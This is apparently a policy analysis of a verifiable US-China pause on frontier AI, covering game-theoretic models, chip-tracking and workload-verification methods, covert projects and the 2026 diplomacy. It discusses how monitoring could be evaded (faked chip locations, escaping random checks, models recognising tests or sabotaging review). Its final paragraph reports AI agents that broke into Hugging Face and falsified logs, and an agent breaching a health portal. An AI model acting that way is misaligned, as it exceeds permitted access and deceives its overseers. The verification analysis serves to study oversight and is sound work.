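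Cheaper monitoring makes an agreement between rivals with equal compute possible. At half the baseline cost, the shortest affordable window is about 3.4 months, below the 4.4 that the leader has at the start, and by the formula the agreement would last about five months. Making up for the loss of the hardware lead would require cutting the cost of monitoring to roughly a quarter of the baseline, at which the agreement would last about 18 months.

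If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead. How long a pause can last then depends on how large a lead a state needs to dominate its rival. According to Gan, an agreement between such equals would hold until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, until month 5.7 if it is nine months, and could never start if it is six. People who think a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive should therefore be the most pessimistic about a pause between equals.

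Gan counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen systems, even though the leader in the original example still finishes first. But under the same equations, an undetected follower with equal compute reaches the final level in about 20 months, long before the leader restarts in month 36, and so wins the race.

### Matched safety research as a treaty term

The states can also make the agreement last longer by increasing its benefits. In the baseline, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, so much of the danger left after a long pause comes from the follower's systems. Gan considers a treaty under which both countries do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In the simulations, this cuts the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

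Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the risk in the game, lowering it from 10 to 6.8 percent. This raises the value of an agreement to each state, before monitoring, from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out is a little less tempting, and each state will give up a little more to prevent it, so both can tolerate a window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9. The agreement lasts until month 25.5, and each further percentage point cut from the risk extends it by about two months.

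This small change in payoff has a large effect because the protection ends if either side defects, so a follower that breaks out goes back to its own weaker safety programme. The term does not slow the breakout. It would be just enough to allow an agreement with a follower that copies nothing and has half the leader's compute, where the catch-up time starts at 6.0 months, but not with one that has equal compute. If monitoring also cost half as much, an agreement with an equal-compute follower could last about nine months by the same formula.

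Inspectors would have to confirm that the research was real. Gan finds that the gain disappears if this check raises the unit cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. Counting the chips assigned to safety projects might cost little, since inspectors would already be in the data centres. Judging whether the projects are useful would cost far more, though publishing the findings would let outsiders help judge them.

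The benefit is greatest where development is slow. When Gan lengthens the period at full speed to 36 months, matched research cuts the remaining risk after a 36-month pause from 10.3 to 1.5 percent, because almost all of that risk came from the follower. This gives the leader a reason to want the term apart from its effect on cheating.

### Whether the leader should tolerate it

In the model, hardware catch-up is simply a loss for the leader, but the model assumes that the follower would sign an agreement that keeps it behind. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A predicts China would agree partly because it is losing the race, so an "enforced tie" would suit it. An agreement that preserved American superiority would offer China much less. Yishan, a commentator whom Mowshowitz discusses, thinks Beijing might accept equality but would reject terms that lock in an American lead. If so, Mowshowitz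 fears that no terms would satisfy both sides without large concessions elsewhere, though he notes that many deals that once looked impossible were eventually signed.

The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they limited their strategic missiles after the Soviets had roughly caught up. Some people who want a pause conclude that chip export controls make one less likely, because the controls antagonise Beijing and, by widening the American lead, increase what Washington would give up by accepting equality. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because a country with enough warheads to destroy its enemy gains little from a few more, while a few months' lead in AI might matter a great deal.

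A follower with better prospects also has more reason to keep an agreement. Gan's baseline gives each state half of the control over AI if the two race, and the agreement lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last until month 10.8, or month 2.9 at 60 percent. If the leader expected 45 percent, it would last until month 25.7. More chips would presumably improve the follower's share, which would offset some of the harm from its shorter catch-up time. Gan varies the two separately, so the model does not show which effect is larger.

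Another argument for tolerance, made by one Plan A co-author, is that while a deal holds, it is better for AI to improve through more compute than through better algorithms, because algorithms leak to covert projects whereas governments can secure data centres. Extra compute also makes up for efficiency lost to safety measures, a loss that is hardest on China because it has far fewer chips. If the treaty bans an efficient but dangerous method, for example, Chinese systems would fall further behind unless China got more hardware.

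The first argument against tolerance is that it would weaken Washington's bargaining power. Washington can offer access to American chips in return for inspections, but that offer is worth nothing once China has comparable chips. This is a good reason not to give the chips away, but a weaker reason to withhold them indefinitely, because the offer also loses value as Huawei improves. If Chan is right that controls speed up China's chip industry in the long run, the United States would get the most for its chips by trading them early.

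The objection that the deal might fail is harder to answer. If it did, China would enter the new race with hardware it would not otherwise have had, and the United States could not take it back. American officials would have to weigh that loss against the chance that refusing parity means no agreement, which would leave them in the present race with their lead intact.

Much of the conflict comes from letting total compute grow while China's share rises. A common ceiling on chips would let China approach the American level while limiting the growth that shortens both countries' response windows. The MIRI draft allows for a cap on production, though for other reasons. China's research would still speed up until the country reached the ceiling, and the United States would have to stop building data centres to which its companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars.

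### The compute overhang and data centres in Mongolia

Compute that accumulates during a pause would make progress faster once training resumed, whether the pause ended on schedule or in a dispute. This is called the compute overhang, or "dry tinder". In Gan's model, developing systems better than the best human experts takes 18 months at full speed if work begins at once, 11.2 months after a 12-month pause, 6.5 after 24 months and 3.6 after 36. A 24-month pause therefore delays these systems by only about 12.5 months.

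Risk still falls sharply in Gan's simulations despite the faster restart, because the months of safety research count in full. But the model leaves out the main reason people fear an overhang. In its hazard equation, a step up in capability adds the same danger whether developers take it in a month or a week. If fast steps are more dangerous because they leave too little time to notice problems, Gan's low risk estimates for long pauses are too optimistic. Plan A would create a much larger overhang than a simple pause, because it calls for compute to grow a hundredfold within a few years.

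Plan A's answer is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and for China to build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its machines there. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own data centres as it withdrew, so that the other could not seize them. Both would then fall back on agreed reserves at home, much smaller than the destroyed stock and divided roughly as compute had been before the deal. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction.

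The idea would help preserve the response window, because a state that openly broke the agreement would lose most of the chips it had gained during the pause, and research would slow to roughly its original speed. The other state could also destroy the hardware within its reach instead of joining a race. The Plan A co-author quoted above prefers these sites to distant ones because he thinks they make a war over the data centres less likely. If the sites were remote, each side might hope to capture the machines, or might decide that attacking them was not worth it.

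The threat becomes less believable as the data centres become more useful. By the late 2030s in the scenario, most Americans live on what AI produces. A president who ordered the machines in Mongolia destroyed would shut down much of the American economy, and would have good reason to hesitate while diplomats looked for a way out. China would face the same choice in Canada, but that wouldn't make either government more willing to act first. Each country could also cut power to its rival's data centres next door during an ordinary trade dispute, which would give it leverage unrelated to AI safety.

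Mutual destruction of data centres would also benefit whoever had hidden chips. A covert project much smaller than the declared data centres would be far more powerful relative to what remained after they were destroyed. The agreed reserves would therefore have to be large enough to outmatch it, which would bring back part of the overhang. The plan also needs the consent of Mongolia and Canada, and would alarm investors. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected the market crash on the day of the deal to be 30 to 50 percent as large as the crash that would follow a government decision to dismantle the chip industry altogether.

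That critic would prefer to dismantle it. Both sides would destroy many of their existing chips, the factories and the EUV machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. He estimates that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another. An AI Futures Project author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a real strategic advantage in a world without other advanced computers. The critic thought spies would probably find such a project, and that a country that had just blown up its own chip factories would not hesitate to bomb it. He also argued that hidden AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over some of the vast stock of data centres and robots that the deal had allowed both countries to build.

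## How each side could check that the other has stopped

To check a pause, each government would have to find out where its rival's AI chips are and what they are running. The rival would first declare its chips and data centres, and inspectors would confirm the list. Monitors would then check that the declared chips were not doing frontier training, while intelligence services looked for undeclared chips. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once if the rival let them in. The equipment for checking what the chips are running exists only as prototypes, and intelligence searches can make it less likely that a hidden site exists but can't rule it out.

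### Finding and counting the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI can't do without it. Advanced chips are also easier to trace than ideas, since only a few companies make them. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register with a government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell. To find chips already in use, officials would start with the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects officials to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other's auditors could visit.

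*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm where chips are. The simpler way is for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. This requires permission to enter but no new technology. The other way is for each chip to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so this method needs chips that resist tampering better than current ones do.

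Either method can confirm that a declared chip is where it should be, but not that the state has declared all its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists as a main challenge that a state can show an inspector the chips it has but can't prove that it has no others.

### Checking what the declared chips are doing

One method is for a data centre's owner to keep a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors test the entries, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited training run. The MIRI draft's cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would leave little room for error. The draft estimates that 16 H100s need two years to reach it, which is about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses that many in under three hours. To rule out one prohibited run in a year, its owner would have to account for all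 but 0.03 percent of the chips' time. A higher cap would allow more unexplained time.

The MIRI draft allows for slower connections, which would avoid much of this accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Training a large model across many groups means repeatedly sending corrections to all its parameters between them. For a model with a trillion parameters, sending one full set of corrections at 10 megabytes a second would take more than a day, assuming one byte per parameter. Engineers could probably limit the connections this way with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. It is uncertain how much this would slow training, because there is little research on training large models over such slow links.

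The most ambitious designs would let inspectors check individual computations without seeing the data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes attaching small devices called network taps to a data centre's cables. A tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes. The inspecting state receives only the fingerprints and later picks some records at random. The owner, who has kept the data, must then feed the matching data into a sealed computer, which checks the fingerprints, reruns the computation and releases only an answer of an agreed kind, such as whether an approved model produced a given output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the taps that does not depend on a processor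 both sides trust, because neither government is likely to trust a chip its rival has made.

Random checks are enough because a state that cheats in secret has to escape every one of them. If inspectors rerun each record with probability $p$, and $n$ of the records are false, the chance that they find none is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If inspectors rerun one record in a thousand, chosen at random, a state with 1,000 false records has a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, and a state with 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. These figures assume that the taps cover every cable and the sealed computer works as intended.

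Large numbers of checks also produce false alarms. Cankaya expects automated screening to cover millions of workloads a day, so if even one honest record in a million failed, inspectors would find a discrepancy every day or so. A faulty chip or a software error can look exactly like cheating. If the inspecting state treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, the checks will deter nobody. Cankaya therefore wants long testing to learn which errors are common, and a procedure, agreed in advance, for disclosing more and more information until the two sides can tell a fault from a breach.

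A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed computer. It proves mathematically that a computation followed an agreed program and reveals nothing else about the data. One outside reader of Plan A found in small experiments that producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the computation itself. He thought the method might still be practical, because a data centre using 0.1 percent of its compute for proofs could prove one output token (a word or part of a word) in every billion. A Plan A co-author liked the idea but had heard from specialists that a long conversation could multiply the computation needed by a further 10,000, and the two did not settle the question.

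### How close the equipment is

Estimates of how long the monitoring technology would take to develop vary widely. Astral Codex Ten says the technology in Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, has recommended grants to organisations building it. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used. The exception was one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

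Cankaya is aiming for a system that a state could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than a hundredth. No one has yet met these requirements. Cankaya puts the upfront cost of the system's outermost part, the taps between a data centre and the outside world, at under 0.01 percent of the cost of the centre in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Traffic inside the centre is far heavier, and a state would probably have to install taps there in stages.

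The working systems are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the engineering company's pilot, which will record and rerun computations on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s between them, inside a research institute that will direct independent attempts to defeat the equipment. The project will take 18 months, including installation, and the plan is to publish the results even if the equipment fails. Lucid Computing's announcement, *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to get from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. It also reports Amodo's assessment of the wider field, which is that the basic algorithms have advanced well, but the security of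 the rerunning computers, the reporting of results and the physical audits are all behind schedule, and nobody has started attacking the rerunning systems to test them.

One or two years therefore looks optimistic for equipment that two hostile governments would rely on, unless they fund a much larger effort than the present one. A pause could start sooner with cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a building and disconnect cables don't need a cryptographic proof. They think verification is probably feasible for many agreements even at short notice, provided governments want it enough to allow that access.

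### Looking for what nobody declared

None of this equipment works at a site that inspectors don't know about. Lucid Computing admits this. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya excludes undeclared data centres from his system's scope and considers them more a political problem than a technical one.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten verification methods into those a state can use alone, those that require its rival to admit inspectors, and those that depend on agreements about hardware. The search for secret sites would have to begin with the first group, which arms control treaties call national technical means. Treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to gather intelligence this way and forbade the other to interfere.

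Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both available now, to be the best ways of finding covert projects. He points to the American securities regulator as a model for rewards. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's family. For suspicious buildings, one precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice and bars the host from refusing. No member has ever used this right, so although states have agreed to such a clause, it is unclear how they would behave if a rival invoked it.

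One member of the AI Futures Project has a median estimate that a competent covert project by the Chinese government could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, and a co-author thinks the figure for the United States would be similar. Under Plan A, that co-author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes AI development under the deal, or gets far enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 percent. These estimates are judgements, and *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

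By the project's own figures, half a percent of the world's advanced compute in 2025 was about half of DeepSeek's share and about a thirtieth of Google's. Gan's model assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a project with a thirtieth of a leading company's chips would work at about 18 percent of that company's speed, compared with 13 percent for the model's baseline follower. The rule may well fail for a project so small and isolated, which would struggle to recruit and could not learn from serving customers. But if it roughly holds, a 20 percent risk is not alarmist.

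### Why research is harder to check than hardware

Scher's 2026 paper discusses how anyone could verify the MIRI draft's restrictions on research into better AI methods. It leaves open which research a government should prohibit.

Testing a new idea may take very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. Under the draft, an owner could keep 16 H100s unregistered, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

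Two things make the task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure an idea works need more chips, which makes them more visible. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold efficiency gain that now takes about a year would take at least ten years, and the draft's cap on training would weaken slowly enough for officials to keep up.

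That calculation works only while people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a covert project can easily copy its AI researchers and no longer needs rare experts who might talk to a journalist or a foreign embassy. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the systems running on chips they know about. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research restrictions too, and thinks it becomes more serious the later the agreement comes.

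He lists 28 possible measures. Eight target covert projects; twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies; five concern the use of declared chips; and three aim to keep dangerous models or knowledge from spreading. For declared organisations, he favours having an AI system read a company's code and report only whether it contains prohibited research, so that no foreign inspector sees the rest. The company would have to prove that the review happened every time, and the AI system would have to be competent, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the check. Human auditors could also work on site, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

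Scher also sees value in checking the code of every large training run on declared chips for methods that have been neither published nor approved. Someone might still discover such a method in secret, but could not use it in the world's largest data centres. If regular tests of new models showed an unexplained jump in ability, that would suggest that a restriction had failed. These tests are less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested.

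Whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements by employees could be in place quickly, while most checks on how chips are used still need development. Scher is unsure how easy verification would be overall, partly because nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of compute slows their research. If it slows research severely, limits on chips would do much to slow it further during a pause, and governments would need fewer of the intrusive measures.

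### Openness and secrecy

Inspection can reveal the secrets a state most wants to protect. If the agreement covers military systems, foreign officials will be close to military computers. Companies fear that inspections will expose their customers' data, their methods and above all their model weights. Cankaya's sealed computer is designed to reduce these risks, but some information may always leak. By one estimate, physical isolation could limit secret transmissions from a monitored site to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take 250 years, but sending out a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds.

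Publishing the methods would remove that worry, but it would also let people running a covert project read them. The AI Futures Project has compared three policies. The percentages below are rough guesses by one of its members.

| Policy | Who sees the research | Progress that a covert project could obtain and use | Safety-relevant information the wider world would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone sees training code and algorithms; weights and some data stay secret | 38% | 90% |
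| Filtered transparency | Chosen auditors and researchers work in long isolation and pass on agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Isolated auditors send out little more than an occasional yes or no | 7% | 0% |

The figures for leaked progress come from a simple average. The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a thief can exploit only by obtaining the weights. If $a$ is the share of algorithmic progress that leaks and $m$ the share of weights that leaks, the total is

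$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}m.$$

For total research transparency, $a$ is 67 percent and $m$ is 10 percent. The published table labels the 67 percent as progress *defended*, but the totals come out right only if it is progress leaked. Plan A would aim for most progress to come from compute. If algorithms and data supplied only a quarter of progress, total transparency would leak 24 percent of all progress, as much as filtered transparency does under the original assumption.

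The project prefers total research transparency partly because American and Chinese regulators could then compare their rules directly, without a central body that holds everyone's secrets. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the policy because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them. On these estimates, however, a covert project gets more than five times as much as it would under algorithmic security. That tradeoff is reasonable if the hidden project has very few chips and algorithms improve slowly, but governments could not withdraw a dangerous discovery once it was public.

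### The surveillance objection

Many critics of Plan A objected that tracking every AI chip would require an "Orwellian dystopia" or "global panopticon". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules resemble US rules for addictive medicines, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and record sales. Doctors and patients find this tiresome and sometimes face shortages, but the country hasn't become a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them than drug factories. He adds that hardly anyone noticed when the Trump administration required chipmakers in January 2026 to check their customers' identities and physical security, among other things.

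Alexander argues that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to limit sales or have the chips redesigned so that they couldn't train AI. He concedes that the ban on new open-weight models after 2030 is a more serious drawback. Plan A would compensate by publishing algorithms, so that many companies in several countries could build comparable systems, but he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without publishing the algorithms.

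His reply is convincing about factories and data centres. It doesn't cover the measures Scher considers for research, which include monitoring software on employees' computers, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations against people willing to join a covert project. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The Plan A team rejects surveillance of researchers and accepts that algorithms will leak as a result. To prevent those leaks, a government would have to accept much more of what the critics fear.

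### People who interpret the evidence

Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the two governments would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and that each would have to believe the other was not using inspections to spy.

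Another critic argues that Plan A can check chips but not how people behave. Somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy is a bookkeeping error or the first sign of a covert project, and that person may have strong reasons to prefer one answer. In the failures that the AI Futures Project itself imagines, the monitoring often works, but regulators defer to companies or officials approve systems whose risks they have underestimated. The prospect of losing its data centres may discourage a state from cheating, but it won't change the mind of an official who has convinced himself that an alarm is false.

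The critic proposes a published code of conduct for the people in charge, starting with truthfulness. This seems weak, since inspectors have no way to check whether an official is honest with himself. Cankaya's agreed procedure for investigating mismatches would help more, because it would leave less to an official's judgement. The two governments could extend it by writing down beforehand which findings entitle a state to inspect further and which entitle it to resume training. They would still argue over unclear cases, but less often and for less time.

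## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept the terms

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to limit training. President Trump had said that America would not slow down. He later promised "joint guardrails" with China but did not explain what they were. No Chinese official appears to have endorsed a pause or a cap on training.

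### What the governments have agreed

The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The plan became more definite when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet that promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The fact sheet left unclear which incidents would count and how much each side would tell the other.

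Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

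Most public information about the results comes from American officials who spoke after returning home. Trump announced the joint guardrails on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, no date and no explanation of how the two countries would apply them. Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This was potentially the meeting's most concrete result, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

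### Why Washington refuses to slow down

On the day Xi left Washington in September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was far ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," he said, adding that some people put the lead at two years.

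Epoch AI estimated that one leading Chinese model that autumn was six to seven months behind. If Trump were right about America's lead, the country could pause for longer than most proposals assume without losing it, but he drew the opposite conclusion: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was objecting to sharing technology, but the same attitude would make inspections difficult.

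Bessent has a different objection. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Center, a liberal think tank in Washington, says this can be read optimistically, to mean that Chinese cooperation could change American policy, or pessimistically, to mean that it would not. If Bessent meant what he said, a Chinese commitment that America could verify would resolve his objection, but not that of Trump, who wants to keep America's lead and thinks a slowdown would endanger it.

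The administration has been stricter with American companies than these remarks suggest. The Center describes a secret system that amounts to licensing for frontier models. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures restrict the release of models that companies have already trained, so they fall far short of a pause in training. But they show that the administration will accept some commercial loss when it thinks a model is dangerous.

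At the APEC summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a day later he announced the guardrails. The two statements are compatible if he wants a deal between two governments with no international body above them. Such a deal would fit a mutual pause fairly well, but Trump would like some of Plan A's terms much less. Plan A would put America's new data centres in Mongolia, and on 20 November he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

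Congress may favor stricter limits on AI than the president does. The Democrats won control in the November midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. However, her statement was about restricting American laboratories, and the president, not Congress, negotiates with Beijing.

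### What Beijing has asked for

Xi's public statements on AI have been fairly consistent. At the White House in September, he said China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate. He said they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other" and that people should keep control of the technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). In Shenzhen, he again called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has spoken of using the dialogue to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

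The phrase "human control" commits China to very little. A government could claim to have human control after testing its models, registering them, keeping a person in charge of weapons, or stopping training. The Center for American Progress notes that people in China define "loss of control" in many ways, so the two governments could agree on the phrase while meaning different things.

Friedman points out that official Chinese policy supports AI safety along with sovereignty, home-grown technology and "development rights", the idea that a country is entitled to the technology it needs to grow and that others should not deny it. If a limit on training took effect while China was behind, Beijing could easily see it as such a denial. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending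 on how Beijing sees its technological and economic position. If that continues, China's willingness to accept limits will depend partly on how far behind Beijing thinks it is.

Export controls are Beijing's most immediate complaint. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

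The closest thing to Chinese interest in limits on AI was a post by China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, around the beginning of September. Many observers took it as a signal of Beijing's conditions for talks. The post said that the governments should distinguish a genuine security threat from technological competition, and that any American rules must apply equally to American companies, with third-party audits. CCTV also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Such regulation could in principle include a limit on training, but the post does not bind the Chinese government.

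The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is mostly met, because American states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models. That assessment is generous, because the audits don't begin until January 2028 and China would have difficulty confirming that federal rules that are still secret applied equally to everyone.

### The bargaining problem

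Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that a shared danger does not settle who gains from an agreement. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These concessions give Beijing good reasons to sign, but they are the ones Washington is least likely to make. Washington would more readily accept a deal that kept America decisively ahead, but Beijing would see that as a way of containing China. Better inspections would not help if one side found the terms unacceptable even if both sides obeyed them. Friedman reports that Plan A's authors individually put the chance of it happening at only 3 to 15 percent.

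The payoffs in Gan's game can show when this problem is fatal. Let $r$ be the share of control over AI that a state expects if both race, and $s$ the share it would get under an agreement. Let $q$ be the chance of catastrophe in a race and $p$ the chance under a mutual pause. The state prefers the agreement if

$$(1-p)(1+4s) - 0.2 \;\geq\; (1-q)(1+4r) - 0.8.$$

Suppose Washington expects a race to leave it with 90 percent of the control, while Beijing, which thinks it can catch up, expects 50 percent. These expectations add up to 140 percent, so at least one government is too optimistic. The table gives the smallest share each would accept.

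| What both governments believe about the danger | Washington's minimum | Beijing's minimum | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% in a race, 10% in a pause (Gan's figures) | 35% | 8% | Yes |
| 5% in a race, 2% in a pause | 71% | 32% | No, because the minimums exceed 100% |

At Gan's level of danger, the two governments can disagree badly about who would win and still have plenty of room to bargain. At the lower level, the same disagreement leaves no room for a deal, though one would be possible if Beijing shared Washington's view that America would get 90 percent. So Friedman's problem is worst when both governments think the danger is small and each is confident of winning the race. The payoffs are invented, and the calculation assumes that negotiators can divide control over AI and that both sides keep their word. Friedman particularly doubts that both sides would keep their word,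 because monitoring cannot give a state a reason to stay in an agreement as the balance of power changes.

The current situation looks more like the second row. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

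Friedman suggests easing export controls with conditions attached. But Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, still the best American chip that China is allowed to buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Chinese companies have little interest in the H200, Washington would have to offer something better, but Trump said on 20 November that he wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

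The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would think it needed a deal. He puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. He is unsure whether the American lead would be enough to dominate or, if it would, whether Beijing would recognise the danger. An AI Futures Project author replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more, since the side falling behind usually wants one most. That is fair, but it leaves open whether both would ever want a deal at the same time, which may be most likely when neither is sure of winning.

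The critic also objects that Plan A's mutual threat to destroy data centres would have leaders exchange an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one. If China relied less on AI chips than America did, it might even gain from setting off the destruction. With nuclear weapons, radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no similarly clear signal that an AI project is dangerous, and experts disagree about the danger.

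Readers of the critique raised two further problems. If only America adopted Plan A's openness, China could copy what American companies published, including designs that American regulators had rejected as unsafe. Governments might also accept the monitoring but drop the privacy protections, since they will always prefer a version of the plan that gives them more power. The AI Futures Project author answered that power shared among several governments, some of them democratic, is still much less bad than a single global dictator. That is probably right, but governments may still want the surveillance without the safeguards.

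Even willing leaders would need support at home and abroad. Friedman notes that American laboratories and data centres are private, that courts protect property and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily but is badly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure about military work. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are part of the chip supply chain and would want something in return for joining. The temporary withdrawal of Mythos and Fable suggests that an American president can restrain companies faster than Friedman implies, but a ten-year agreement would have to survive several elections.

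### Whether fear of AI could change the bargain

Supporters of a pause hope that both governments will become more frightened, because greater perceived danger makes a deal easier. Recent accidents give them some reason for that hope. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

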